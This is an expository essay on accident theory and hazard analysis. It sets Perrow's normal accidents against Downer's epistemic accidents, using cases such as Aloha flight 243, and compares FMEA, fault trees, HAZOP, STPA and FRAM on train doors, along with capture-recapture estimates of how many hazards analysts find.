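In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, Downer (2010) accepts that normal accidents exist but thinks that Perrow missed another unavoidable kind. Perrow uses the term *component failure accident* for one that begins with a single broken part and spreads predictably, and he holds that careful engineers could have prevented it. Downer replies that care is sometimes not enough, because a good test can support a false belief.

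Downer gives the reason most clearly in a later chapter, *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (2019). A test has to resemble real use in every way that matters, and an engineer has to decide which ways those are. Countless things might matter and she can control only some of them, so she relies on a theory of how the machine works. Often the same theory shaped the design. If it is wrong, it leads to a flaw in the design and to a test that misses the flaw. She could check the test, but the check would rest on further assumptions. Philosophers call this difficulty the *problem of relevance*. Downer calls an accident *epistemic* when its cause is a false assumption that people had good reason to hold beforehand.

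### Aloha Airlines flight 243

On 28 April 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 took off from Hilo in Hawaii and climbed to 24,000 feet, where an 18-foot length of its fuselage tore away and left passengers in the open air. The pilots could still control the aircraft and landed at a nearby airport. Sixty-five people were hurt, and a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, died when the rush of air carried her out of the cabin.

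Downer traces the failure to the joints in the aircraft's skin, where Boeing had glued and riveted overlapping aluminium sheets. On early 737s the glue came on a tape that workers had to keep refrigerated until they used it. The bond was weak if the tape was so cold that moisture condensed on it, or so warm that it began to set early. On the Aloha aircraft, salt water crept between badly bonded sheets and corroded them. The corrosion pushed the sheets apart and strained the rivets, and fatigue cracks (cracks that grow under repeated loading) spread from the rivet holes.

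Boeing's designers had expected cracks. They divided the skin into panels 10 inches square and bordered each panel with reinforcing strips called tear straps. A crack that reached a strap would change direction, and the panel would flap open and release the cabin pressure in a controlled way. They also designed the fuselage to survive a tear of up to 40 inches, because the worst damage they could imagine was a broken engine blade ripping through the cabin.

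To test this, Boeing's engineers drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section of fuselage, and the holes stayed shorter than 40 inches and opened safely. They also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice the number of cycles planned for its service life, and found no major cracks. They later retested an old airframe, which behaved as the company had calculated.

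Engineers knew that microscopic cracks could form around rivet holes, which they called *multiple site damage*. They did not worry much about it, because they believed that no such crack could grow from an undetectable size to 40 inches between two inspections. They had not considered that the cracks might join. On flight 243, a row of tiny cracks at separate rivets suddenly joined into one tear longer than 40 inches, and the tear straps could not contain it.

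Boeing had tested for the number of pressurisation cycles because engineers thought this determined how fast a fuselage aged. The test fuselage was new, well bonded and kept in a dry laboratory, whereas the Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, had weak joints and had spent its life making short flights through warm, salty air. Inspectors were unlikely to find what the tests had missed, because even modern equipment cannot detect a crack shorter than about 0.04 inches, and aluminium alloys show no useful sign of fatigue until they crack.

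### How the two kinds of accident differ

Downer compares normal and epistemic accidents on five points:

| | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| **Can anyone foresee it?** | No, there are too many combinations | No, the false belief looks sound |
| **Where is it most likely?** | In complex, tightly coupled systems | In highly innovative systems |
| **Will it happen again?** | Hardly ever in the same form | Probably, until someone corrects the belief |
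| **Does it challenge engineers' theories?** | Rarely, since everyone knows that valves stick | Yes |
| **Does it teach anything?** | Only that odd combinations happen | A good deal |

Recurrence matters most for prevention. Downer thinks that if flight 243 had vanished over the ocean, other 737s would have failed in the same way. The de Havilland Comet, one of the first jet airliners, is a precedent. Early in 1954 a Comet broke up over the sea, and investigators could not work out why. They recovered the wreckage only after another Comet broke up four months later, and then discovered that the corners of the square windows concentrated the stress. An industry can learn from epistemic accidents if it investigates each one and keeps its designs similar enough for the lessons to apply.

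Downer's point about innovation is less convincing. He thinks new materials bring unknown dangers, whereas Perrow credited them with making aircraft safer. But the aircraft on flight 243 was made of aluminium, one of the most familiar materials in aviation, and its flaw came to light only because it grew old.

Three Mile Island does not fit neatly into its column either. Downer writes that its exact combination of faults might not recur in ten thousand years. That may be true, but the most dangerous part of the combination had already occurred at Davis-Besse 18 months earlier. The accident also taught engineers that steam in the core could produce very misleading readings, which Perrow notes the designers had not imagined. Most of what went wrong therefore came from the combination of faults, but a mistaken belief also contributed.

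### Could someone have caught the error?

Downer concedes that some readers will prefer a more ordinary explanation of flight 243. The NTSB blamed deficient maintenance by the airline, which protested that it had complied with the regulator's rules. The industry had also long known about the faulty bonding on some early 737s, which is awkward for Downer. An engineer who knew about it could have asked how a badly bonded fuselage would age in sea air, though finding the answer would have taken years of testing.

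Downer's other cases are open to similar doubts. The sea wall at Fukushima, the Japanese nuclear plant that a tsunami flooded in 2011, matched the best estimates of the largest possible earthquake when the plant was designed. By 2011 it arguably no longer did, as he acknowledges, and the operator could have raised the wall.

In the 1990s, a German company altered a common soil bacterium so that it would turn farm waste into alcohol. American regulators' standard tests used sterile soil, where the bacterium had no other organisms to interact with. When researchers in Oregon tried it in soil containing live organisms, wheat plants died within two weeks. How close the bacterium came to release is disputed, and one of the researchers retracted a claim that regulators had approved field trials. Downer tells the story to show how a reasonable test can mislead, but it also shows that people other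 than the original testers, with a different idea of what matters, can catch the mistake before anyone gets hurt.

Downer gives a general argument that epistemic accidents must exist. He reasons that some accidents result from false beliefs, and that even the most rigorous beliefs contain some uncertainty. The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because all the false beliefs that cause accidents might have been careless ones that better work would have corrected. He also needs to show that some rigorous beliefs turn out to be false and that lives depend on them. This is very likely true, given how many machines depend on such beliefs, but it is a claim about how often something happens, which logic alone cannot establish. Even if some epistemic accidents are bound to occur, any given accident might have been avoidable, so the conclusion doesn't excuse anyone in particular.

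### Organisations that rarely fail

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, gave Perrow a more optimistic answer. They studied organisations that do dangerous work for years with few accidents, mainly air traffic control and two American aircraft carriers, and called them *high-reliability organisations*. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) summarises the traits these organisations were supposed to share, including deep technical expertise, a high priority on safety and a habit of learning from problems. Carriers also seemed to have solved Perrow's dilemma about who should decide, because they have a strict chain of command but let even the most junior sailor call off a landing.

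*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that these were the wrong organisations to study. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft well apart and divide the sky into sectors, which gives them time to correct mistakes. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay its flights or send them elsewhere. Both systems are loosely coupled, and the Berkeley researchers themselves reported that staff knew almost everything technical about their work. Their good record is therefore roughly what Perrow would have predicted. The junior sailor's authority is also narrower than it sounds, because he can stop a landing but not order one.

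The space shuttle was a much harder case. It had just over 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, and at any time NASA had more than 3,000 waivers in force that allowed it to fly with unresolved problems. Dulac and colleagues doubt that a commitment to safety means much in such an organisation unless its managers also have a way to decide which risks to accept.

Scott Sagan, an American political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by examining how well each explained accidents and near misses in the history of the US nuclear arsenal. According to Perrow, Sagan found high-reliability theory inadequate. Training was often ineffective, the military frequently failed to learn from accidents, and rival groups put their own interests ahead of safety. Sagan also argued that backup systems can do more harm than good.

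Perrow has a stake in this debate, and Leveson and colleagues point out that readers could see Sagan's near misses as lucky escapes or as evidence that the defences held. There has never been an accidental nuclear detonation. Choosing between the two readings would require knowing how likely a detonation was in each case, and neither theory offers a way to work that out.

### Can anyone tell which systems are prone?

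The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins criticised the theory in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), before he turned to Three Mile Island. He argues that the theory covers very few accidents, has badly defined concepts, is wrong in some important respects and is of little use to policymakers. He adds that later versions, which bring in group interests and power, amount to a different theory.

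Perrow accepts that his theory applies to only a few accidents, and he regards Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Challenger launch and the Exxon Valdez oil spill as avoidable. Downer argues that the theory can still be true of the accidents it does cover, and that knowing some accidents cannot be prevented is useful because a society can then decide not to build the systems in which they happen.

But a society can do that only if it can tell which systems they are, so Hopkins's complaint about definitions is the more serious one. Perrow classes assembly lines as loosely coupled, while Downer, explaining the same theory, calls them tightly coupled because one stoppage halts the whole line. Perrow also admitted, in a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, that he may have judged an industry's complexity and coupling partly by how often it had accidents. If so, his classification cannot explain those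 accidents.

Leveson and colleagues go further and say that the grid does not match actual accident rates. Airliners and nuclear weapons are in the dangerous cell but have excellent records, while manufacturing is in a safe one although many refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates. This is not quite fair to Perrow, who listed chemical plants separately, in the dangerous cell, and was predicting only system accidents, which by his own account are a small minority of accidents. A proper test would measure complexity and coupling plant by plant and count the accidents. Perrow cites one such study of chemical plants, by Wolf and Berniker, which he says supports the theory.

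Their other criticism, that Perrow classifies whole industries, is stronger, because two plants in one industry can have very different designs. He reports that Canadian reactors are said to be more forgiving than American ones, but less efficient. Engineers can often choose a looser or simpler design if someone will pay for it, so being nuclear does not by itself determine a plant's place on Perrow's grid.

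### Preventing the state without predicting the sequence

Dulac and colleagues argue against Perrow by distinguishing a dangerous state from the sequence of events that leads to it. They agree that engineers usually cannot predict every way a complex system might fail, but point out that shipbuilders provide lifeboats without knowing what will sink the ship.

At Three Mile Island, this would have saved the analyst from considering 41 billion sets of valves. She could have started from the hazard of the core losing its water and asked how the operators would know. That question would have led her directly to the missing water gauge and to an indicator that showed the commands sent to a valve instead of the valve's position.

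Perrow would object that every added device makes the system more complex. An official at Babcock & Wilcox was reluctant to recommend a water gauge for much the same reason. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, fitted as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan, broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But Dulac and colleagues reply that Perrow considers only extra layers of protection, which are among the least effective remedies. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove a connection between two processes or shape plugs so that they fit only the right socket. After Three Mile Island, Babcock & Wilcox made its reactors shut down whenever the turbine did, which made the troublesome relief valve less important but kept the reactors out of service for more of the time.

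This reply is weaker against Downer, because a guard may itself depend on a false belief. Boeing followed something like Leveson's advice with the 737 by adding tear straps meant to contain a rupture whatever its cause. The straps failed because their designers were wrong about how long a rupture could be. Seat belts did better on flight 243, where they held the passengers in a cabin without a roof. Designers could foresee that a passenger might be thrown from her seat without understanding metal fatigue.

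Each side has to concede something. Perrow has shown that nobody can list every sequence of events, but not that nobody can foresee where those sequences lead. The Berkeley researchers have shown that people can do some dangerous work safely for decades, but mostly where they had time to correct mistakes. Leveson and her colleagues have to accept that an engineer can have good evidence for an estimate of how bad a dangerous state can get and still be wrong. Where such a mistake could kill thousands of people, Perrow's advice to abandon or drastically scale back the system still deserves an answer. Downer can say that some such mistakes exist today, but he cannot identify them, because engineers who knew of them would already be correcting them.

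## How do engineers search for hazards before anything goes wrong?

Engineers cannot search for a flaw that nobody has reason to suspect, but they have some reason to suspect most hazards. They call a structured advance search for hazards a *hazard analysis*. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) puts the number of safety analysis techniques in industry at more than 100, of which analysts regularly use only a few. Three of the oldest and best known are failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), fault tree analysis and HAZOP. Two newer ones, STPA and FRAM, grew out of the accident models of Leveson and Hollnagel respectively.

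The automatic doors of a train are simple enough to analyse with all five. In a basic version, a motor moves the doors, a door sensor detects whether they have closed and whether anything is in the way, and a motion signal shows whether the train is moving. A small computer, called the controller, reads these signals and commands the motor. The driver presses buttons to ask for the doors to open or close. When a light in the cab shows that the doors are closed and locked, the driver checks the platform and starts the train.

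The UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) has investigated a number of accidents in which doors like these trapped a passenger and the train dragged them along the platform. RAIB's *Passenger trapped in doors and dragged at Wood Street station* lists several of them.

### Going through the parts: FMEA

An analyst using FMEA lists the system's parts, writes down the ways each part could fail, and works out what each failure would do to the whole system. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, traces the method to a procedure for American weapons in 1949. NASA later used it in the Apollo programme. Part of the table for the doors might look like this:

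| Part | Failure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Motor | Jams with the doors shut | Passengers cannot get out |
| Motor | Runs without a command | Doors may open between stations |
| Door sensor | Stops detecting obstructions | Doors close on a passenger |
| Door sensor | Always reports an obstruction | Train cannot leave |
| Motion signal | Shows "stopped" while the train is moving | Controller may open the doors at speed |

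The analyst then decides which failures matter most, often by scoring each from 1 to 10 for how severe its effect is, how often it happens and how hard it is to detect, then multiplying the three scores. A sensor that has stopped detecting obstructions might score 9, 2 and 8, for a product of 144. A sensor that always reports an obstruction might score 4, 6 and 6, which gives the same product, although this failure only delays the train. The product is therefore a poor measure of danger, but it gives a rough idea of where to look first.

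FMEA suits engineers who want to know which parts to make more reliable. Thomas points out that it is less suitable for safety, because the analyst spends as much effort on harmless failures as on dangerous ones. The analyst also considers failures one at a time, and so can miss two that do harm only in combination. Because the method starts from failures, it will not find accidents in which nothing fails.

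In July 2015 a passenger reached the platform at Hayes & Harlington station, in west London, as a train's doors were about to close, and put her hand between them, expecting them to reopen. The driver did not notice that she was trapped, and the train dragged her about 19 metres before she fell and injured her head, hand and back, according to RAIB's *Passenger accident at Hayes & Harlington station* (2016). RAIB warned after a similar accident at Wood Street, in north-east London, that a hand does not always trigger the doors' obstacle detection. The FMEA table has a row for a broken sensor, but none for a working sensor that does not detect a hand.

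### Working back from the outcome: fault trees

Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised fault tree analysis in 1961 to study the Minuteman missile, which they needed to be sure would never launch by accident. The analyst starts with one bad outcome, the *top event*, and asks what could immediately cause it. She joins the causes with an OR gate if any one of them is enough, or an AND gate if it takes all of them together. She then does the same for each cause until she reaches *basic events*, which she does not break down further. A small tree for the doors might be:

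- Train leaves with a passenger caught in the doors (AND)
  - The doors close on a passenger
  - The controller wrongly registers the doorway as clear (OR)
    - The door sensor fails
    - The controller's software has a fault
  - The driver does not notice the passenger

A *cut set* is any group of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. It is a *minimal cut set* if removing any one of the events would prevent the top event. This tree has two minimal cut sets. One consists of the passenger in the doors, the sensor failure and the driver's oversight, and the other has the software fault in place of the sensor failure. Both include the driver's oversight, so improving the driver's view of the platform reduces the risk from both.

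Real fault trees soon grow too large to check by eye. *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014) works through a water supply with two pumps, either of which can supply the water alone. Each pump can fail in four ways, so there are 16 minimal cut sets. If the basic events are independent and their probabilities are known, the analyst can multiply the probabilities within each minimal cut set and add the results. The sum is a good estimate of the top event's probability as long as the probabilities are small.

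Thomas's main complaint is that the tree only records what the analyst has already thought of. In a tree for an aircraft collision alert, for example, the analysts included the alert not appearing and the air traffic controller taking it for a false alarm, but not the controller failing to see it. The method also has no rule for when to stop, and analysts often stop where the causes are no longer obvious. Software often appears as a single box labelled "software failure", which doesn't help the programmer who has to make the software safe.

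### What is a second sensor worth?

Suppose that the door sensor fails to detect an obstruction 1 time in 1,000. An engineer fits a second sensor of the same type and has the controller reopen the doors if either one detects something. The doors now stay closed on a passenger only if both sensors fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of that is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or 1 in a million.

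Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, explains why this calculation is attractive. Engineers can test a sensor for long enough to see failures that happen 1 time in 1,000, but demonstrating a rate of 1 in a million directly takes far more tests. Multiplying failure probabilities lets them claim reliability that they could never show in a laboratory. Aviation regulators rely on this when they demand no more than one failure in a billion hours.

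But the two sensors sit in the same door frame. The same ice can cover both, and the same technician can set both wrongly. Suppose a tenth of each sensor's failures come from a cause that disables both. The chance of a shared failure is 0.1 × 0.001, or 0.0001. The chance that both fail for separate reasons is (0.9 × 0.001)², or about 0.0000008. The total is about 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times the first answer.

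A third sensor exposed to the same causes would hardly help, because the shared failures alone would still come to 1 in 10,000. If the engineer instead cut the shared portion from a tenth to a hundredth, two sensors would fail together about 1 time in 91,000. She might do this by using two different kinds, such as a light beam and a pressure strip. The shared portion is hard to measure because two components fail together far less often than either fails alone.

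Downer gives two examples of shared causes that engineers had overlooked. In 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean, although it could fly fairly safely on one. Airlines had thought this so unlikely that they taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. Volcanic ash had stopped the engines, and they restarted once the aircraft had glided below the ash cloud. In 1996 the guidance computer of the Ariane 5 rocket shut down after producing a number too large for it to handle. Its identical backup did the same a few milliseconds later.

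A backup can also break without anyone noticing. If one of the two door sensors failed last month and the train has relied on the other since, the risk is back to 1 in 1,000.

The driver is also a kind of backup, but a less independent one than the fault tree suggests. RAIB's *Summary of Learning 03* (2026) reports that railway and tram staff have treated the light that shows the doors are locked as proof that nobody is trapped, and have made only a cursory final check. As an invented example, suppose that the doors have closed on a hand, that the sensor misses it 1 time in 1,000, and that an attentive driver overlooks the passenger 1 time in 100. The chance that both miss it is 1 in 100,000. If half of all drivers trust the light and do not look, the chance rises to about 1 in 2,000, because those drivers miss the passenger whenever the sensor does.

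### Asking with guide words: HAZOP

Engineers at the British company ICI developed HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, for chemical plants in the 1960s. A team that includes designers and operators goes through a diagram of the plant and considers each flow, such as coolant moving through a pipe. The team combines each flow with guide words from a fixed list, including "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "late". Each combination describes a departure from what the designers intended, and the team asks what could cause it, what would happen as a result and what would stop it.

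In the train doors, the flows are mostly signals and movements:

| Flow | Guide word | Departure from the design | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion signal | No | The signal is lost | Controller keeps the last value, "stopped", and lets the doors open |
| Door movement | More | The doors close too fast | A slow passenger cannot get clear |
| Closing alarm | Less | The alarm is too short | Passengers get too little warning |
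| "Doors locked" light | Late | The light stays on after the doors reopen | Driver starts the train with the doors open |
| Request to open | As well as | Somebody presses the button while the doors are closing | Controller does something nobody specified |

The last row resembles a real case on Britain's Class 390 trains, where passengers were falling as they got off and staff did not fully understand why until a station camera recorded it. Network Rail's *Class 390 Door Steps*, a case study by the company that runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, traces the falls to a retractable step at the door. The step went limp if somebody pressed a door button partway through the cycle. The alarm was also too short, and the doors closed too fast for some passengers. Network Rail concluded that engineers should use guide words as prompts when looking for hazards, and that software should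 respond safely to unexpected inputs.

HAZOP would probably also lead a team to the undetected hand, since an obvious question is why there might be no obstruction signal, and one answer is that the sensor cannot detect a hand. HAZOP works less well when something is missing from the diagram. The basic door system has no signal showing whether the train is alongside a platform, and a team cannot apply "no" or "late" to a flow that nobody has drawn. Hollnagel (2018), in *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, objects that users of FMEA and HAZOP study each item in detail before considering how the items relate to one another.

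### Asking what a command could do: STPA

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the analyst begins with the losses to prevent and leaves the parts until later. Thomas, who wrote the main chapter of the *STPA Handbook*, works through the train doors as his example. His losses are that a passenger falls out, that a closing door hits someone, and that people are trapped inside during an emergency. From these he derives three hazards:

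- H-1: the doors close on someone in the doorway.
- H-2: the doors open while the train is moving or is not lined up with a platform.
- H-3: people cannot get out in an emergency.

Next the analyst draws the control structure. In the basic system, the driver is at the top and sends requests to the door controller, which sends commands to the motor, which moves the doors. The door sensor and the motion signal send feedback to the controller, and the light sends feedback to the driver. The analyst then asks what information each controller needs to avoid the hazards. The door controller needs a signal showing whether the train is at a platform to avoid H-2, and one showing whether there is an emergency to avoid H-3. The basic system has neither signal, while Thomas's version of the controller has both. An analyst would find this gap before any detailed design existed, without considering any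 failures.

The third step is to find the *unsafe control actions*. A command can be unsafe in four ways, and the analyst goes through all of them for every command. Thomas's results for "open doors" are:

| Type | Unsafe when | Hazard | Harmless when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | There is an emergency, or the doors have closed on someone | H-3, H-1 | The train makes an ordinary stop |
| Given | The train is moving, or has stopped away from a platform | H-2 | The train has stopped at a platform |
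| Given too early or too late | The train has not yet stopped, or people are waiting to escape | H-2, H-3 | The doors open late at an ordinary stop |
| Stopped too soon or lasting too long | The doors stop partway during an emergency | H-3 | The doors stop partway at an ordinary stop |

Keeping the doors shut at an ordinary stop counts as harmless only because nobody listed inconvenience as a loss. The analyst turns each unsafe action into a requirement, such as "the controller must not open the doors while the train is moving".

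To make the search more thorough, Thomas breaks the circumstances down into variables. For a train, these are whether it is moving, whether it is at a platform, and whether there is an emergency, which gives eight combinations. A computer can list all of them for every command, and the engineers then remove the harmless ones. The software must never give a command in a combination where giving it is hazardous, and must always give it where withholding it is hazardous.

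If a train catches fire while it is moving, passengers may fall out if the doors open and suffocate if the doors stay shut. No software can solve this. Thomas assumes that passengers can walk into the next carriage, which is a requirement for the whole train that an analyst studying only the controller would be unlikely to find.

Thomas also settles another conflict in his table without comment. He treats opening the doors as safe in any emergency once the train has stopped, although H-2 counts opening them away from a platform as a hazard. Opening them is probably right in a fire, but the train might have stopped on a viaduct or beside a live rail. He could fix this by adding another variable, but only if he thought of it.

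In the last step the analyst writes *loss scenarios*, which explain how each unsafe action could come about. One kind explains why a controller would give the wrong command. In an example from Leveson and Thomas, an aircraft's automatic brake controller uses wheel speed to detect whether the aircraft has stopped. The anti-skid system can briefly stop the wheels while the aircraft is still moving, so the controller registers the aircraft as stationary and does not brake. The same could happen on a train whose motion signal comes from its wheels. If the wheels lock and slide on a wet rail, the signal shows "stopped" even though no part has broken, and a driver who presses the button a little early will open the doors on a moving train.

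The other kind of scenario covers correct commands that have no effect, such as an order to open the doors in an emergency when the motor has lost power.

Thomas's example covers only the door controller, but the driver also gives commands. An analyst who asks when it would be unsafe to start the train will write "while someone is caught in the doors". She will then ask why a driver might start it then, and one possible reason is that the driver relies on the light to judge whether the doorway is clear. RAIB thought that the light might have misled the driver at Hayes & Harlington. *Safety Analysis and Design Improvement* (2025), a thesis, applies STPA to stations with doors on the platform as well as on the train. It describes a passenger standing unnoticed between the two sets of doors when the train leaves, which can also happen with every component working.

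Thomas admits that the findings for a simple train door are fairly obvious, but he says STPA has identified safety requirements in spacecraft, air transport and missile defence that nobody had considered during normal development. He helped develop the method, so he is not a neutral judge of it.

### Asking how the work usually goes: FRAM

In Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), the analyst first lists a job's *functions*, meaning everything that people, machines or organisations have to do to get it done, and writes each as a verb, such as "to close the doors". She then describes each function by up to six aspects:

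| Aspect | Meaning | "To close the doors" |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it works on | The driver's request |
| Output | What it produces | Closed doors |
| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | The train is standing at a platform |
| Resource | What it needs or uses up while it runs | Electric power |
| Control | What guides or regulates it | The departure procedure |
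| Time | When it must happen, or how long it may take | The scheduled departure |

Every aspect of a function except its output has to be the output of some other function. The driver's request comes from the function "to check that passengers have boarded", which depends on what the passengers do. The analyst stops at functions she can assume will stay constant during the job, such as writing the timetable.

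The second step is to describe how much each output varies. An output can come too early, on time, too late or not at all, and it can be precise, acceptable or imprecise. Hollnagel assumes by default that machines vary little, that people vary often and widely, and that organisations change slowly but by large amounts. Third, the analyst looks for places where variations could amplify one another, starting with functions that have many connections. The last step is to recommend ways to monitor the variation, reduce it where it does harm and encourage it where it helps.

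An accident at Ealing Broadway station in west London shows how small variations can combine. According to RAIB's *Passenger trapped and dragged at Ealing Broadway* (2026), the driver closed the doors while people were still getting on and off, and a passenger tried to board as they closed. The door system did not detect the passenger's trapped hand, and the driver, unaware of it, started the train. It dragged the passenger for about 12 metres before another passenger and a member of staff pulled them free. In FRAM's terms, the door closing was early, the boarding was late, and the driver's check was imprecise. Drivers often close doors at crowded platforms and passengers often run for them, usually without anyone getting hurt.

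Steiner (2024) used FRAM to anticipate hazards. He interviewed train drivers and observed them for eight full shifts, built separate models for experts and novices, and then observed eight more shifts to check the models and add the variations. In one of his scenarios, a driver is mistaken about the train's length and stops in the wrong place, so the doors open beyond the end of the platform. The basic door system cannot prevent this, because the controller detects only that the train has stopped.

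Steiner's scenario can be written as a chain of events, which any of the older methods could have recorded. FRAM's contribution was the fieldwork, since an analyst working from the parts list would have little reason to wonder how long the driver thinks the train is. FRAM gives less help in deciding which of the many possible combinations of variation deserve attention, and Hollnagel says that analysts have to do this by hand.

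### What the analyst has to supply

With any of these methods, the analyst first has to decide where the system ends. Leveson and Thomas advise including whatever the designers have some control over. In Thomas's example the system ends at the door controller, and his three losses don't include a train dragging someone along a platform, so an analyst could complete every table correctly and still miss the accident at Hayes & Harlington. In Teikari's more drastic example, an analyst assumes that a nuclear power station always has electricity from outside, and so never considers losing both the grid and the emergency supply.

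The analyst also needs a description of the system, which is a list of parts for FMEA and a diagram of flows for HAZOP. Leveson points out that the older methods need a fairly detailed design, which engineers have only when changes have become expensive. An STPA analyst can begin with one controller, one command and one process. But with any method, the description can include mistaken beliefs held by the people who supplied it. An analyst at Shell Moerdijk, for example, would probably have written down the mistaken belief that ethylbenzene does not react with the catalyst.

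Analysts also need imagination, and claims that a method is complete can hide how much they need. Leveson and Thomas say that their four types of unsafe control action are provably complete. That is plausible, since a command is either given or not, and if given it has a time and a duration. However, an analyst still has to think of possibilities such as the wheels sliding on a wet rail. Hollnagel says that FRAM ensures that analysts identify all the necessary functions, because every loose end leads to another function. But analysts can still miss a function that nobody has connected to another, because it leaves no loose end.

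The analyst also has to be trying to find hazards. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in Afghanistan, and the official report, which Leveson cites, concluded that the people assessing it had concentrated on showing that it was safe instead of looking for unsafe features. Even an engineer who is looking for hazards may know the system too well to guess how other people will use it. Some passengers think that train doors reopen for a hand as lift doors do, as RAIB noted after Wood Street. The doors' designer knows that they may not, so she would have to ask passengers or watch them on a busy platform to learn what they expect.

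## What share of hazards do these methods find?

Nobody knows how many hazards a system has, so the share an analyst has found cannot be measured directly. Researchers have instead compared hazard lists with whatever was available, such as another team's list, accident reports or a list written by experts. Few have published numbers, and most of those who did looked at a single system.

### Two contractors, one piece of equipment

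The UK Ministry of Defence had an unusual chance to compare two hazard lists when it paid two contractors to compete for the same contract for land vehicle equipment. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) describes the comparison. Both contractors started from the same statement of what users needed, worked to the same safety standard, and used HAZOP along with checklists and experience from similar projects. One spent 344 hours on three early safety tasks and the other spent 350.

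Each contractor kept a log of the hazards it found. An independent safety auditor compared the two logs halfway through this phase of the project. A different auditor, who had not seen the first results, compared them again at the end.

The auditors first had to decide which entries described the same hazard. "Exposure to excessive noise" and "High audible noise level" were fairly easy to match, although the second might also cover an enemy hearing the vehicle. One contractor had separate entries for stress, poor training and poor manuals where the other had written only "Human error". Some entries had no match, even though the hazards were not obscure. For example, one contractor listed excessive vibration but not inadequate ventilation, and the other did the reverse.

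### Estimating the hazards that nobody listed

Biologists can estimate how many animals live in a place without counting them all, using a method called *capture-recapture*. Suppose they net 20 fish in a lake, tag them and put them back. Later they net 30 fish and find tags on 15. Half of the second catch has tags, so the 20 tagged fish are probably about half of the fish in the lake, which makes about 40 in total.

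Caseley and colleagues treated one contractor's hazards as the tagged fish and the other's as the second catch. If N1 and N2 are the numbers of hazards the two teams found, and N12 is the number that both found, the estimated total is

N = N1 × N2 / N12.

The formula assumes that the first team found the same share of all hazards as it found of the second team's hazards. That share, N12 / N2, therefore also measures how complete the first team's search was.

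The Ministry was considering some extra features at the halfway point and later dropped them, so there are two sets of halfway figures:

| | Halfway, with extra features | Halfway, without them | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1's hazards | 46 | 45 | 40 |
| Contractor 2's hazards | 40 | 33 | 41 |
| Hazards on both lists | 22 | 22 | 35 |
| Hazards on at least one list | 64 | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 84 | 68 | 47 |
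| Contractor 1's estimated share | 55% | 67% | 85% |
| Contractor 2's estimated share | 48% | 49% | 88% |

Halfway through, the estimated total was 46 × 40 / 22, or about 84 hazards, and each team had found roughly half. At the end, the estimate was 40 × 41 / 35, or about 47, and each team had found 85 to 88%. Caseley and colleagues think the teams improved as their analysis matured, and suggest that it may be realistic to expect to find about 85% of hazards early in a project.

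These figures don't show how much of the improvement came from better analysis. The halfway logs already contained 56 different hazards without the extra features, 9 more than the estimated total at the end. Some hazards may have disappeared as the designs settled, and the teams may have merged entries. But a different auditor did the matching, and an auditor who accepts looser matches will find more hazards in common and so estimate a smaller total. Caseley and colleagues acknowledge that matching is subjective.

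The comparison was useful even so, because the Ministry could tell the winning contractor about hazards it might have missed.

### When both teams find the easy hazards

Capture-recapture works only if the two searches are independent and every hazard is equally easy to find. Caseley and colleagues give an example in which one team lists 30 hazards and another lists 20, all of which are also on the first list. The formula gives a total of 30, which suggests that the first team found everything. That may be true, but the second team may instead have done a hasty job and listed only the obvious hazards, which any team would find.

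A made-up system shows how large the error can be. Suppose it has 60 hazards, of which 30 are easy and 30 are hard. Each team has a 90% chance of finding any easy hazard and a 10% chance of finding any hard one. On average each team finds 27 easy hazards and 3 hard ones, which makes 30. The expected overlap is 30 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 24.3 easy hazards and 30 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.3 hard ones, about 24.6 in all. The formula then gives

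30 × 30 / 24.6 ≈ 37 hazards.

Each team seems to have found 82% of the hazards but has really found half. The two lists look much like the contractors' lists at the end of the Ministry's project, so the true figure could be much lower than an estimate of 85%.

The formula also leaves out any hazard that neither team could have found. If two teams of Shell's own engineers had analysed the Moerdijk reactor, both would probably have missed the reaction between ethylbenzene and the catalyst, and the close match between their lists would have been falsely reassuring.

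The formula can also give too high a total if one team knows mostly about software and the other mostly about engines, because they will have few hazards in common, or if an auditor fails to spot matching entries. In the Ministry's project a total that is too low seems more likely, because two teams with the same standard, the same method and similar checklists will tend to think of the same hazards.

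### Comparing HAZOP with accident reports

Caseley and colleagues also report figures from Suokas's study of several methods, published by the Technical Research Centre of Finland in 1985. Suokas measured *reliability* as the share of all the hazards found in an experiment that one person or team found. *Coverage* was the share that one method found, counting only hazards of the kind that method looks for. *Validity* was the share of the hazards in accident reports that the method also found.

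HAZOP scored 89% for coverage and 71% for validity. Its reliability reached 100% in only one of three experiments and fell as low as 50% when Suokas also counted the events and lasting conditions that could lead to an accident. In one case, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. In another, analysts missed more than 40% of the hazards in one part of the system.

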